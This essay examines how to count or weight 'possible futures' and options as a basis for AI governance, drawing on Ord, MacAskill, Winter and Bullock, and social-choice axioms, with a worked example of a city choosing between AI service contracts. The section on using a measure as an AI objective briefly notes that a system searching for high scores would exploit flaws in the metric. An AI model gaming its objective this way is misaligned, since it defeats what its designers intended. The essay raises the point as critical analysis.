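# Measuring the space of possible futures as a basis for AI governance: what an option count would have to capture

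## What possibility space means and who wants to govern AI by it

A possibility space is the set of futures that could still come about from the present state of the world. The idea has recently entered AI governance, the study of the rules and institutions that societies use to steer how AI is built and used. Advanced AI might close off futures on a large scale and for a long time. A ruler could use it to make a dictatorship permanent. On a smaller scale, a city could hand a public service to a single supplier and find ten years later that no rival has survived. Several writers therefore propose judging decisions about AI by how many futures, or how many choices, they leave open, though most offer no way to count them.

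The number of possible futures depends on the grain of the description, meaning how finely it distinguishes one future from another. A description that records only whether a city has a bus service next year allows two futures, while one that records the full timetable allows millions. An option is an outcome or course of action that a given person or group could choose to bring about, and an opportunity set is all the options open to one chooser at one time. An option count is any number meant to measure how many options there are, whether it counts each as one or gives some more weight than others.

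### Possible in principle and possible for someone

Suppose an AI system turns down a resident's claim for housing benefit. It is logically possible for a human official to reconsider the claim, since this involves no contradiction. It is also physically possible, since the official exists and no law of nature prevents it. Whether the resident can get the claim reconsidered depends on a deadline, a form in a second language and one clerk with four thousand appeals to handle. If the resident cannot, the reconsideration is in the possibility space but not in the resident's opportunity set.

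The best-known argument for keeping futures open uses a very broad sense of "possible". In *The precipice*, a book on the risks of human extinction and collapse, the philosopher Ord (2020) describes losing humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". He explains in the second chapter that this potential consists of all the futures still open to humanity, including achievements that depend on means nobody has yet invented. Choices can remove futures from this set but never add any, so any loss is permanent.

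The breadth of the definition explains that last claim. Write F(s) for the futures possible from a state of the world s. If the world moves from s to a later state t, any future that can follow t could already have followed s, by way of t. So F(t) is a subset of F(s), and a possibility space in this wide sense can only shrink or stay the same. Opportunity sets can also grow. A woman who learns to read at forty gains options that were always physically possible but that she did not have. Anyone who wants governments to widen options, as opposed to protecting them, must therefore mean what particular people can bring about. Ord uses "potential" for something else. In a passage that appears in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, it is what humanity can achieve through the combined actions of every human, which no single chooser controls.

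Maheshwari, in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, points out that the set of open futures also contains genocides and long years of mass suffering, so extinction would be bad partly because it would remove those. Maheshwari suggests that Ord could either include only good futures in the set or say that extinction is bad because it destroys the particular kind of future that fulfils humanity's positive potential. Either change would make the count depend on a judgement about which futures are good.

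Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, raises a different problem, which lies in the notion of possibility. Perhaps nothing ever becomes impossible, since even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could restore humanity. In that case, nothing anyone did would change a count of bare possibilities much. In her other example, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, with about a 1 per cent chance that somebody overthrows it. The good futures all remain possible, but the takeover is clearly still a catastrophe. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value, the average of how good the futures are, weighted by their probabilities. Hopster, writing in the journal *Prometheus* about how values may change, would also leave out possibilities with no serious chance of coming true, and notes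 that little has been said about where that cut-off lies.

Greaves's conclusion is a serious challenge to option counting in general, because someone who has both the probabilities and the values does not need a count. Counting is useful only when people can say roughly what is likely but cannot agree on, or do not yet know, what is good.

### The proposals for AI

The philosopher William MacAskill treats openness largely as a matter of timing. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he lists ways to delay events that would force civilisation onto one path, though he says nobody has yet vetted these ideas in depth. They include preventing autocracy once AI can replace human labour, postponing decisions about who may claim resources in space, and slowing the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. The most concrete idea is to make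 commitments explicitly temporary, so that any major new law or institution would lapse after, say, twenty years unless legislators renewed it. Thomas Jefferson held that every law naturally expires after nineteen years. Intelsat, the multinational project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Making them temporary helped bring in countries other than the United States, and negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years.

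These measures can conflict. One way to slow the intelligence explosion is for a single country or coalition to get far enough ahead that it can pause without losing its lead, but MacAskill acknowledges that a long lead raises the risk of autocracy. Resolving that conflict would require some estimate of how much of the space of possible futures each course would rule out. MacAskill also treats steering as a separate task. If events do push civilisation onto one path, someone has to make sure the path is good, and keeping options open doesn't help with that.

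Fae Initiative is a project that publishes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Its *Possibility Space Ethics* (2025) bases all of ethics on openness. In this account, an act is good if it increases the options of the person who acts and of others, and bad if it restricts them. Possibility space has a mental side, which is what people can imagine and express, and a physical side, which is what they can do with the available technology and resources, and the printing press widened both. On this view, drunk driving is wrong because it may take away another person's options, as is denying people food or shelter, which leaves them little room to explore.

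Fae Initiative suggests two rough estimates. The simpler one is the number of options available to an individual over time. The more complex one is the amount of novel information that interactions within a system can generate, which would favour societies somewhere between rigid order and chaos. Fae Initiative proposes the second partly because it speculates that future independent AI systems will be curious, and so will want an interesting world with free people in it. But the two estimates can give different results. A website that produces endless machine-made songs generates plenty of new information but gives hardly anyone a new option. When a patient gains the right to refuse a treatment, that adds an option but generates next to no information. Fae Initiative has no rule for such cases, expects that capable AI systems may have to do the estimating, and names measurement as the problem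 that future research must solve. For present-day AI agents, it wants only a passable default for when they cannot consult anyone, and it still prefers that they check with people when there is time.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, focus on the options of governments. They assume that there is a real chance within ten years of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did; that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to handle it; that a technology with such military uses will need some government oversight; and that the capacity for competent oversight takes years to build. They conclude that governments should hold back from heavy regulation now and prepare to regulate well later, at almost any financial cost. Given the stakes, they argue, even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being a waste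 would pay for itself many times over. They are more concerned about harm to innovation.

Their programme consists mostly of reporting duties for AI companies, whistleblower protections, government testing of models, better security against theft, and hiring. It also includes rules that officials can update. A California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than six million on the final training run of the base model behind its leading system. An agency could have changed the threshold quickly, whereas the legislature would have needed a new bill.

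Winter and Bullock come closest to comparing sizes when they discuss a 2025 proposal in Congress to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. Congress passes few laws (27 in 2023), so the ban would probably have stayed in force with no federal law to replace the state laws it blocked. They write that it would have shrunk the "regulatory option space". They don't put a number on the loss, but they hardly need one in this case, because the ban would only have removed options.

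Emergency powers are a harder case. Broader powers would let a government do more, and Winter and Bullock decline to recommend them because a government could turn them on its own citizens. That judgement seems right, but we could not reach it by counting only the government's options. We would need either a view about which options are bad or a second count, of the citizens' options, to compare with the first.

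### The appeal of not deciding what is good

People who would rather not settle what a good future is have different reasons for wanting to keep options open. One is doubt about present values. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes passages from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* in which the ideal is a "long reflection", a safe and stable period, centuries long if necessary, when people work out what a flourishing society would be before they do anything irreversible. Ord similarly hopes to leave choices to descendants who will know more. On this view, open options are a means, and their value depends on someone eventually choosing well.

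Fae Initiative gives a different kind of reason. A government that maximises happiness might sedate people, and one that maximises a fixed idea of well-being might run their lives for them, but one that maximises options seems to have less excuse for either. People can also add their own ethics on top of that goal, and options may be easier to estimate than happiness, which is subjective. The claim about estimation is the weakest, because few of the options that matter in politics come as a list that is easy to count. Counting also involves commitments of its own. Economists have proved that anyone who accepts a few mild-looking conditions must rank opportunity sets solely by the number of options they contain.

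An option count is only partly neutral. Fae Initiative itself speaks at one point of increasing "non-harmful" choices, and somebody has to decide which choices those are. But a count can narrow the area of dispute. Two residents who disagree about religion and the proper size of the state may still agree that a twenty-year monopoly on a public service is a loss, without first working out a theory of the good life.

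### Four uses for a measure

A measure of possibility space must be most exact when it serves as an AI system's objective, so that the system takes whatever action scores highest. *Ethophysics* (Usk, 2026), a highly speculative draft, proposes this use. The score of a state is the share of its successor states that go on branching, computed recursively into the future, and the system may close a branch only if it keeps an archive of what was there before. Usk argues that such a score cannot be gamed, but this is hard to believe, because somebody must still decide what counts as a separate branch, and a system that searches hard enough for high scores will exploit any mistake in that decision. A related and better-studied measure in computer science scores a state by how well an agent there could pursue many different goals.

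An option count can also act as a constraint. The system pursues some other aim, such as booking travel or running a power grid, and its designers forbid actions that reduce people's options by more than a certain amount. Fae Initiative's default for AI agents works roughly this way. A count used like this has to detect large losses reliably, but it doesn't have to rank every pair of harmless actions. It also needs a threshold, because nearly every action removes some option.

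In a policy assessment, officials consider the option count alongside cost and safety, and can overrule it. The count must be comparable across quite different proposals and have realistic error margins. It must also avoid double counting the value that economists already place on waiting for information before an irreversible decision.

Finally, optionality can guide decisions without being measured. Bullock (2026) describes radical optionality as an organising principle for research and consulting at the Institute for Law & AI. When the institute chooses projects and bills to work on, which approach keeps the most options open is typically among its main considerations. Using optionality this way takes little effort and directs attention to steps that are hard to reverse, but it doesn't settle which policy to choose when two policies protect different options, or the options of different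 people.

### Two plans for one city

As a simple example of these difficulties, suppose a city wants an AI service to help residents with benefit claims and medical appointments. Under Plan One, a single supplier gets a twenty-year contract and offers residents eight nearly identical service plans, which differ in the look of the screen and the number of messages per month. Under Plan Two, three suppliers each offer one distinct service plan, and residents choose again every five years.

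On the day of signing, Plan One offers eight options and Plan Two offers three. Over twenty years, a resident under Plan Two chooses four times, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible sequences, while a resident under Plan One has only eight if they choose once. If Plan One's residents could also choose again every five years, they would have 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 sequences, all much alike and with the same supplier. Counting over twenty years instead of on the day of signing reverses the ranking, and a contract clause that would hardly affect anyone's life reverses it again.

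The comparison also depends on whose options one counts. Winter and Bullock would look at the city government, which under Plan One cannot change supplier for twenty years and may by then find no other firm able to run the service. MacAskill's case for temporary commitments favours Plan Two, whose five-year cycle resembles Intelsat's first agreement, while Plan One lasts a year longer than the limit Jefferson wanted for any law. For Ord's purposes the plans are practically equal, since humanity's potential does not depend on one city's procurement.

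Most people would probably say that Plan Two leaves residents more choice. A usable option count has to rank Plan Two higher for the right reason, and the ranking has to be able to change when the facts do. For example, a resident might reasonably prefer Plan One if all three distinct plans are poor, or if switching supplier means a month without benefits.

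## What counts as one option

On the day of signing, Plan One offers eight options only if every service plan on its list counts as one. This way of counting follows from three conditions that most people would accept on a first reading, although it looks crude. The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed the conditions as axioms for ranking opportunity sets by freedom of choice, and proved that only ranking by the number of options satisfies all three.

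### Three axioms that lead to plain counting

Start with a finite list of options. Write A ~ B when two sets offer equal freedom, and A > B when A offers more. The ranking must be consistent, so if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. The axioms are:

- No-choice situations are equal. Someone who can only do x has no choice, and neither does someone who can only do y, so {x} ~ {y}.
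- Two options beat one. For any two different options, {x, y} > {x}.
- Adding the same new option to both sets changes nothing. If an option belongs to neither set, the sets rank the same way with it as without it. Economists call this independence.

The proof begins with sets of equal size. Suppose one resident can deal with the benefits office by phone or website, and another by visit or letter. The no-choice axiom gives {phone} ~ {visit}, and by independence, adding the website to both gives {phone, website} ~ {visit, website}. The no-choice axiom also gives {website} ~ {letter}, and adding the visit to both gives {visit, website} ~ {visit, letter}. So {phone, website} ~ {visit, letter}. The same method works for larger sets, because we can turn the first set into the second by swapping one member at a time, and no swap changes the amount of freedom.

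Next, adding an option to a set always makes it rank strictly higher. The two-beats-one axiom gives {phone, website} > {phone}. Because independence works in both directions, the larger set stays strictly ahead as the same further options are added to both sides, one by one.

The last step is to compare sets of different sizes. A set of eight options, for example, ranks above a set of three, whatever the options are. Any three of the eight tie with the smaller set, because sets of equal size tie, and the full eight rank above those three, because extra options make a set better.

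Pattanaik and Xu call counting a "naive principle" in their own summary, and they did not recommend it as a measure of freedom. Their theorem serves as a warning that anyone who finds its conclusion absurd has to give up at least one axiom. The philosopher Cote writes in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (2021) that they later rejected some of their own conditions for this reason.

The economist Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the axioms to see how much each contributes. If adding a second option need not increase freedom but can never reduce it, the only possible rankings are plain counting and a trivial ranking in which all sets tie. If we also drop half of independence, so that the order must survive when options are added but not when they are removed, rankings that count options only up to some limit also become possible. With a limit of three, Plan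 One's eight options tie with Plan Two's three. But none of these rankings can put three distinct services above eight nearly identical ones. Foster concludes that the no-choice axiom, which treats all options alike when they stand alone, contributes most to these results.

### The red car and the blue car

The axioms imply that a commuter who can travel by train or blue car has the same amount of choice as one who can travel by red car or blue car, although the first seems to have more. The train alone and the red car alone rank equally because neither offers a choice, and adding the blue car to both keeps them equal.

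The no-choice axiom seems harmless here, because a commuter with only a train and one with only a red car both have no choice. Independence fails, because how much an option adds depends on what is already there. A blue car is formally new to both commuters, but it gives the train passenger a second way to travel and the driver only a second colour. Foster's weaker version of independence doesn't help, because the argument involves only adding options, not removing them.

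If colour makes no difference at, all, the two-beats-one axiom also fails, because {red car, blue car} offers no more than {red car}. Weakening only that axiom doesn't solve the problem, because if the other two stay in place, a single pair of options in which the second adds nothing makes every set tie with every other.

One natural fix is to count only the options that matter. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call an option essential if removing it from a set would reduce freedom. To compare two sets, they combine them, identify the essential options in the combined set, and check which original set contains more of those. If every option is essential, this gives the same result as counting all the options.

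This method does not cover exact duplicates. If Plan One's eight service plans were identical, a resident could lose any one of them and be no worse off, so none would be essential, yet losing all eight would leave the resident with no service. Puppe and Xu exclude such cases by assuming that every set contains at least one essential option.

Their method can also rank choices in a circle, so an official who followed it could keep switching between them for ever. Suppose a city could offer a full AI service, three partial services that become pointless once the full one is available, or a phone line and an advice centre that are worth having in any case. The partial services beat the phone line and advice centre by three options to two, and the phone line and advice centre beat the full service by two to one. But the full service beats the partial ones by one to nil, because they don't count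 once it is available.

Puppe and Xu say their method ignores similarity, mainly because of a seemingly harmless condition that inessential options should never affect a comparison. Pattanaik and Xu later developed a ranking based on similarity in *On diversity and freedom of choice* (2000). In *Freedom of choice* (1993), Klemisch-Ahlert considered both the number of options in a set and the range they cover, and found that the two can conflict. Rankings like these require a judgement of how different two options are, which can't be made without first deciding what counts as one option.

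### Eight plans or one

Plan One offers eight options if we list service plans and one if we list suppliers. Both descriptions are accurate and differ only in their level of detail.

The effect is much larger when people count whole futures. Suppose a team describes a country in 2050 by twenty yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain treaty is in force or whether most hospitals use AI for diagnosis. If every combination of answers is possible, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 futures. Another team knows nothing more about what could happen but asks thirty questions, and gets 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824. The second team counts about a thousand times as many futures for the same country only because it asks ten more questions, so the total mostly reflects the team's choice of questions.

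Reporting losses as a share of the total only partly solves this. A policy that settles one question on both lists halves the number of futures on each. But if the longer list includes five more questions that the same policy settles, the policy removes half the futures on the first team's list and 63 out of every 64 on the second's.

### Quantities with no natural size

Many features of the future are quantities, such as temperature or national income, that can take infinitely many values. Economists can extend counting to such cases by comparing sets by length, area or volume. The result depends on which quantity they use.

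Suppose economic growth could average anything from 1 to 7 per cent a year. If we measure futures by growth rate, those above 4 per cent fill half the space, three percentage points out of six. But we can also measure them by how long the economy takes to double in size, which is roughly 70 divided by the growth rate (the rule of 70). Growth of 1 per cent means doubling in 70 years, 4 per cent in 17.5 years and 7 per cent in 10. The space now spans 60 years, and those same futures above 4 per cent fill only 7.5 of them, or an eighth.

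The choice of measure can also change which policy leaves more options open. If one policy allows annual growth of 1 to 3 per cent and another allows 3 to 7 per cent, the second range is twice as wide when measured by growth rate. Measured by doubling time, the first range spans about 47 years and the second about 13, so the first is about three and a half times as wide.

Switching from growth rate to doubling time stretches the low-growth end of the scale and squeezes the high-growth end. A change of units would be harmless, because it multiplies every length by the same factor. Dividing the range into equal steps and counting them doesn't solve this problem, since someone still has to choose between steps of half a percentage point in growth rate and steps of five years in doubling time.

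Using probabilities would remove the ambiguity, because the chance of growth above 4 per cent is the same however we describe growth. But a probability measures how likely those futures are, not how many there are. Using probabilities also brings back Greaves's challenge to counting.

### Carter's physical measure

The political philosopher Ian Carter argues for describing options in terms of physical action. In his 1999 book *A Measure of Freedom*, he measures a person's overall freedom by the quantity of physical action open to them. He argues that freedom is valuable as such, and not only for the particular things it lets people do. A prisoner who is suddenly released is glad to be free before having any plans, and people whose aims may change have reason to want room for aims they don't yet have. Carter told Costella (2021), in *Grounding Equal Freedom*, that a measure that weights options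 by their value misses this, because it only adds up the value of particular freedoms.

Carter builds on a formula by the philosopher Hillel Steiner. If F is the number of actions a person is free to perform and U the number that other people prevent, the person's freedom is F / (F + U). Using the formula requires counting actions, which raises the problem of grain, or how finely to divide them. A driver who puts an arm out of the window is also signalling a turn, and perhaps annoying a passenger. Carter follows the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that this is one action, a bodily movement, under several descriptions.

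Counting movements alone is not enough, since some have far greater effects than others. Carter therefore weights each action by how much space and time it and its foreseeable consequences occupy. If I can start an avalanche by clapping my hands and you can't, my clap counts for more than yours. When two actions would cause the same events, the overlap counts only once, so being able to fire a gun with either hand adds little to being able to fire it with one. To keep the number of actions finite, Carter divides space and time into a grid of small cells.

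This deals with duplicates without appealing to what people value. Twenty-one brands of detergent wash the same clothes in much the same way, so they count for little more than seven. By the same reasoning, Plan One's eight service plans count for little more than one. Space and time also have standard measures, unlike growth rates. Cote asks why Carter needs a grid when he could measure the total region of space and time that a person could affect.

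Physical overlap is a poor guide to how similar options are. Cote compares an Italian town full of pizzerias with a city of Korean, Peruvian and French restaurants. The city offers more choice, but eating in the different pizzerias need not involve more physical overlap than eating in the city's restaurants. The pizzerias are in different buildings, and two of the city's restaurants may be next door to each other. Cote also notes that a person at a computer can watch a film, play chess or mark essays with much the same movements. Carter has a better answer to this example, because a marked essay and a finished film have different consequences later on. But tracing those consequences requires a model of what causes what, and the size of the region they affect may have little to do with what matters to the chooser. *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity*, another critique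 of how Carter handles variety, concludes that the difficulty casts serious doubt on physical measures of freedom in general.

The basic idea behind Steiner's formula is that freedom rises with what people can do and falls with what others prevent, but this idea also fits formulas that rank people differently. Suppose Ann is free to perform 90 actions (F) and others prevent 10 (U), while Ben is free to perform 900 and others prevent 200. Steiner's ratio, F/(F + U), is 0.90 for Ann and about 0.82 for Ben, so Ann is freer. Cote notes that subtracting U from F would fit the same idea. That gives Ann 80 and Ben 700, so Ben is freer.

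The economist Amartya Sen objects to measuring freedom without considering preferences. Someone who wants to walk home may be allowed only to walk, or only to hop on one leg. Both situations contain a single option, but Sen thinks it absurd to say that they offer equal freedom. Foster similarly argues that the no-choice axiom may be the best we can do if we know only that the options are different, but once we know what people prefer, the axiom's defenders have to explain why we should ignore those preferences. Cote disagrees, and is almost certain that two people with no choice are equally unfree. I think the disagreement is partly about the word "freedom". Carter accepts that the value of people's options matters and that officials may want to measure it, but he considers it a separate quantity from how free people are.

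The objection that bears most directly on how finely to divide options comes from the economist Sugden. *Opportunity as a space for individuality* (Sugden 2003) argues that opportunity is valuable but impossible to measure. According to Costella's interview with Carter, the argument is that no measure of quantities of action is neutral, because choosing one depends on some view of what matters. *Opportunity as mutual advantage* (Sugden 2010) adds that measures based on the contents of an opportunity set miss open-ended opportunities.

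Carter largely accepts the point about neutrality but denies that it makes measurement impossible. He says we can choose to measure physical action for ethical reasons and still define the measure without ethical terms. This seems right, and it also applies to option counts. A city may decide to count suppliers because it worries about depending on one company, but two officials with different values can still count them and get the same number.

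### Rankings that survive a change of grain

A fixed grain can therefore support comparisons even if nobody can show that it is correct. Similarly, a price index depends on which basket of goods statisticians choose, but it is still useful for comparing one year with the next. Cote makes a related point about freedom of speech, that we may care only whether a person can criticise the government, not how many sentences they can utter.

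The sensible test of a ranking is whether it stays the same when we divide the options more or less finely. If Plan B leaves open everything that Plan A does and something else besides, the ranking always passes, because every option in A's set is also in B's, so B's count is never lower. The 2025 proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws can be compared with the status quo in this way, because it only removed options. But if each plan has an option that the other lacks, someone can put A ahead by dividing A's extra option into enough parts, or put B ahead by dividing B's.

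So one set ranks above another at every grain only if it contains the other, and most political decisions don't involve sets related in that way. Comparing only such sets leaves most questions open, while counting options answers all of them on a thin basis. Foster describes this as a choice between "severe incompleteness" and "profound arbitrariness".

A large lead can survive a moderate change in how options are described. Suppose A has a options and B has b, and a finer description divides each option into at least m and at most M parts. A then has at least a × m options and B has at most b × M, so A stays ahead whenever a/b is greater than M/m. A ten-to-one lead is safe unless the new description divides some options into at least ten times as many parts as others. If it divides every option into the same number of parts, no ranking changes.

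Suppose one AI policy settles two of the questions on the twenty-question list and a rival settles three. The first leaves 2¹⁸ futures, twice as many as the rival's 2¹⁷. Adding ten questions that neither policy affects multiplies both totals by 1,024 and doesn't change the ranking. But if the first policy settles four of the new questions and the rival settles none, the first leaves 2²⁴ futures and the rival leaves 2²⁷, eight times as many. Anyone who wants the rival to rank higher can therefore make it do so by adding enough questions that only the first policy would settle.

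The test cannot rank the city's two plans until someone limits the grains. Counting suppliers puts Plan Two ahead three to one, while counting service plans puts Plan One ahead eight to three. If each of Plan Two's services also came in three versions (by phone, online or with a caseworker), Plan Two would lead that count nine to eight. The city could reasonably rule out any grain that separates services only by the look of the screen or the number of messages, because residents hardly care about either. Plan Two would then win on every remaining grain. But that result would depend on the city's judgment about which differences matter to residents, and the city should say so, preferably before it sees the bids.

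## How different and how good the options are

If a city counts services that differ only in how their screens look as one option, it treats every difference as counting either fully or not at all. It could instead include every service but count each one only for what it adds to the others.

The crudest way to account for differences between options is to sort them into groups whose members all resemble each other and count the fewest groups needed. Pattanaik and Xu's similarity ranking does this, counting Plan One's eight service plans as one option and leaving Plan Two with three. In *Diversity*, a survey of such measures, the economists Nehring and Puppe object that this method ignores degrees of resemblance.

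### Distances and features

*On Diversity* (Weitzman 1992) starts from the distance between each pair of options. In the simplest version, options join the set one at a time, and each adds its distance from the nearest option already there, so an exact copy adds nothing. Suppose a city offers a phone line, a live chat with a caseworker and an automated website. Officials put the distances at 1 between phone and chat, 2 between chat and website, and 3 between phone and website. Starting from the phone line, the chat adds 1 and the website then adds 2, for a total of 3. If the website joins before the chat, it adds 3 and the chat adds 1, so the same services score 4. The order makes no difference only if, among any three options, the two largest distances are equal, as they are in an evolutionary tree. Weitzman also gives a more general formula, but under it an option can add more to a large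 set than to a small one, which is hard to accept.

*A Theory of Diversity* (Nehring and Puppe, 2002) counts features instead. Each feature has a weight, and a set's score is the total weight of the features that at least one member has, counting each feature once. If whales, rhinoceroses and sharks each get 5 points for features unique to them and 3 points for being a mammal or a fish, each species alone scores 8. A whale and a shark together score 16, but a whale and a rhinoceros score only 13, because both are mammals and that feature is counted once.

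This solves the puzzle of the red and blue cars. As a set grows, a new option adds the same amount or less, because options already in the set may have its features. The blue car therefore adds less for the driver than for the train passenger.

Suppose the city gives 10 points for each supplier and half a point for each service plan's own screen design and message limit together. Plan One scores 10 + 8 × 0.5 = 14, and Plan Two scores 30 + 3 × 0.5 = 31.5. But Plan One's supplier could overtake Plan Two by offering 44 service plans, since 10 + 44 × 0.5 = 32. With any fixed weight above zero, enough trivial differences can outweigh extra suppliers, so the city would have to give trivial features no weight or cap their total.

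Distances are much easier to collect than feature weights. Twenty options have at most 380 distances between them, but 1,048,575 possible features, one for every group of options that might have something in common. Nehring and Puppe showed that the distances are enough if the features nest inside one another like biological classes, in which case Weitzman's simple formula is correct, or if the options lie along a line and each feature covers an unbroken stretch of it. The distances are not enough if, for example, each pair among three options shares a feature that the third lacks. Elsewhere, Nehring and Puppe remark that lines and hierarchies are less natural models for opportunities than for some other things.

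Distances work poorly for futures described by yes-or-no questions, as an example from Nehring and Puppe shows when we apply it to policy. Suppose there are four questions, the second of which is whether an international AI treaty is in force, and we write 1 for yes and 0 for no. One policy leaves open the futures 0000, 0011, 1010 and 0110. A rival leaves open 0000, 0011, 1010 and 1001. In both sets, any two futures differ on exactly two questions, so a measure based on those distances must rank the policies equal. But the rival permanently rules out the treaty, while the first policy leaves all four questions open.

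Weighting features would account for this, but someone has to supply the weights. With twenty questions, Nehring and Puppe's strongest simplifying assumptions reduce the number of weights to 60. One of those assumptions is that the weights for different questions are independent, which is hard to believe for questions about a weapons treaty and about the number of countries that have the weapons.

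Cote's measure also uses distances. It places options as points on a map, draws a bell curve over each, and takes the volume under the outline of all the curves. For two options on a line, the second adds about 6 per cent of the value of a lone option if it is 0.1 units from the first, 52 per cent at one unit and 97 per cent at three. Near-copies count for little, and adding an option never lowers the score. But the curves have a fixed width, so someone still has to decide how many units apart two options must be to count as really different, which is the problem of grain again.

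### Effective numbers

Another family of measures considers how many people use each option. Suppose that under Plan Two, 90 per cent of residents use one supplier and 5 per cent use each of the other two. The chance that two residents picked at random use the same supplier is 0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.815. If n suppliers were equally popular, that chance would be 1/n. The effective number of suppliers is the number of equally popular suppliers that would give the same chance. Here it is 1/0.815, or about 1.2, although there are three suppliers. Ecologists call this measure the inverse Simpson index.

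It is one of a family of measures. If the shares are p₁, p₂ and so on, the effective number is (p₁^α + p₂^α + …)^(1/(1−α)), where a higher α gives more weight to the popular options. For the same three suppliers, α = 0 gives the plain count of 3, α = 1 (taken as a limit) gives about 1.5, α = 2 gives 1.2, and a very large α gives about 1.1. The choice of α can change how two sets of options rank. Three suppliers with shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent rank above two with equal shares when α is 2 (2.2 against 2), but below them when α is very large (about 1.7 against 2). Nehring and Puppe complain that nobody has explained what α stands for, so an assessor has no good reason to prefer one value to another.

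These formulas also treat any two options as either identical or completely different. If Plan One's residents spread evenly over its eight service plans, the effective number is 8, however similar those plans are. Counting near-matches as partial matches corrects this. Each pair of options gets a similarity from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical), and the effective number is 1 divided by the average similarity over random pairs of residents. If every pair of different service plans in Plan One has a similarity of 0.95, the effective number drops to about 1.05. Plan Two, with even shares and a similarity of 0.2 between suppliers, gets about 2.1.

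However, shares of use don't measure how much choice people have. If 90 per cent of residents pick the same one of three suppliers, the shares are the same whether they pick it because it is the best or because the other two have no forms in their language. In the first case each resident still had three options, while in the second an effective number of 1.2 is closer to the truth. The effective number can also fall when an option is added. Two equally popular suppliers give an effective number of 2, but if a newcomer attracts 80 per cent of residents and leaves the others with 10 per cent each, it falls to about 1.5, even though nobody has lost an option.

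### The best option, and the options one might want

Three services can differ from one another and all be poor, and measures of difference do not detect this. Foster distinguishes three cases by how much an assessor knows about the chooser's preferences. An assessor who knows nothing about them can only count the options or use a weaker related method.

If the assessor knows exactly what the person prefers, the natural rule is to judge a set of options only by its best one, which economists call indirect utility. A graduate who is certain to choose civil engineering does equally well with a list of that one career and a list of fifty that includes it. The rule also avoids an odd result of counting options. If a person prefers a caseworker to either a phone line or a website, the rule ranks the caseworker alone above a choice between the other two, whereas a plain count ranks the pair higher.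 Other rules combine the two approaches, for example by comparing the best options first and using the count to break ties. Foster considers such combinations ad hoc until somebody explains why unchosen options should matter to a person whose preferences are fixed and known.

One explanation is that people do not yet know what they will want. In 1979 the economist David Kreps formalized this idea for someone who picks a menu now and an option from it later. Suppose the person never minds having an extra option, and an option that adds nothing to a menu still adds nothing when the menu grows. Kreps proved that this person ranks menus as if they listed the tastes they might later have, took the value of the menu's best option for each taste, and added up those values.

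For example, suppose a resident has an equal chance of being well or housebound next year. If she is well, she will value a website at 8 and home visits at 4. If she is housebound, she will value them at 2 and 10. The website alone is worth 5 on average and home visits alone are worth 7, but having both is worth (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Adding the website to home visits therefore raises the value by 2, although she will use only one of them. If she had to commit before finding out whether she would be well, she would choose home visits, and having both available would be worth only 7. Plan Two's choice every five years has this kind of value only if residents learn what suits them before they have to choose.

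The economist Kenneth Arrow used this average as a measure of freedom. It can rank any two menus, but it requires both probabilities and values, and someone who has those has little use for a count, as Greaves's argument implies. Foster's own rule for the third case, in which a person has several possible preferences, requires no probabilities. One menu offers at least as much "effective freedom" as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference the person might turn out to have. Foster imagines a film lover who wants dancing on some nights and fights on others. She ranks four films in opposite orders in her two moods, so her preference between any two films depends on her mood. In either mood, though, she would rather choose between the first and last films in the ranking than between the middle two.

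This rule leaves many sets unranked, so Foster adds a count to fill the gaps. A set scores one point for each option, available or not, if under every preference the person might have, the set contains something at least as good. Suppose one city offers only a caseworker, and another offers a phone line, a website and a letter. If a resident is sure to rank the four in the order caseworker, phone, website, letter, the caseworker scores 4 and the set of three scores 3. If she might instead move the website to the top, each set scores 3. If she might have any preference at all, no option is sure to be as good as another, so the caseworker scores 1 and the set of three scores 3.

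The first of these results comes from looking only at the best option and the last comes from plain counting, so the two rules are the ends of one scale. Plain counting assumes that a resident might have any preference at all, even for a letter that takes six weeks over a caseworker who answers today. Foster calls the assumptions behind plain counting unrealistic.

### What people in ten countries count

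*Freedom Counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023) tested which of these rules people use. The survey, run in March 2021, covered 4,902 people in Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants read about two men who needed the same minor operation and four days in hospital to recover. The men's insurance plans covered different hospitals, one to three each, and every hospital had percentage scores for its staff and comfort. The choice of hospital could not affect the men's health. In each of 15 comparisons, participants said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which man had the better plan, all things considered.

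The table gives four of the comparisons, with each hospital's staff score before its comfort score.

| Larger menu | Smaller menu | Larger menu gives more freedom | Larger menu is the better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69/91, 71/89 and the very similar 70/90 | 69/91, 71/89 | 73% | 52% |
| 70/90, 71/89 and the different 80/75 | 70/90, 71/89 | 75% | 60% |
| 70/90, 71/89 and the very bad 20/30 | 70/90, 71/89 | 55% | 25% |
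| 70/70, 50/71, 72/65 | 81/92 | 69% | 16% |

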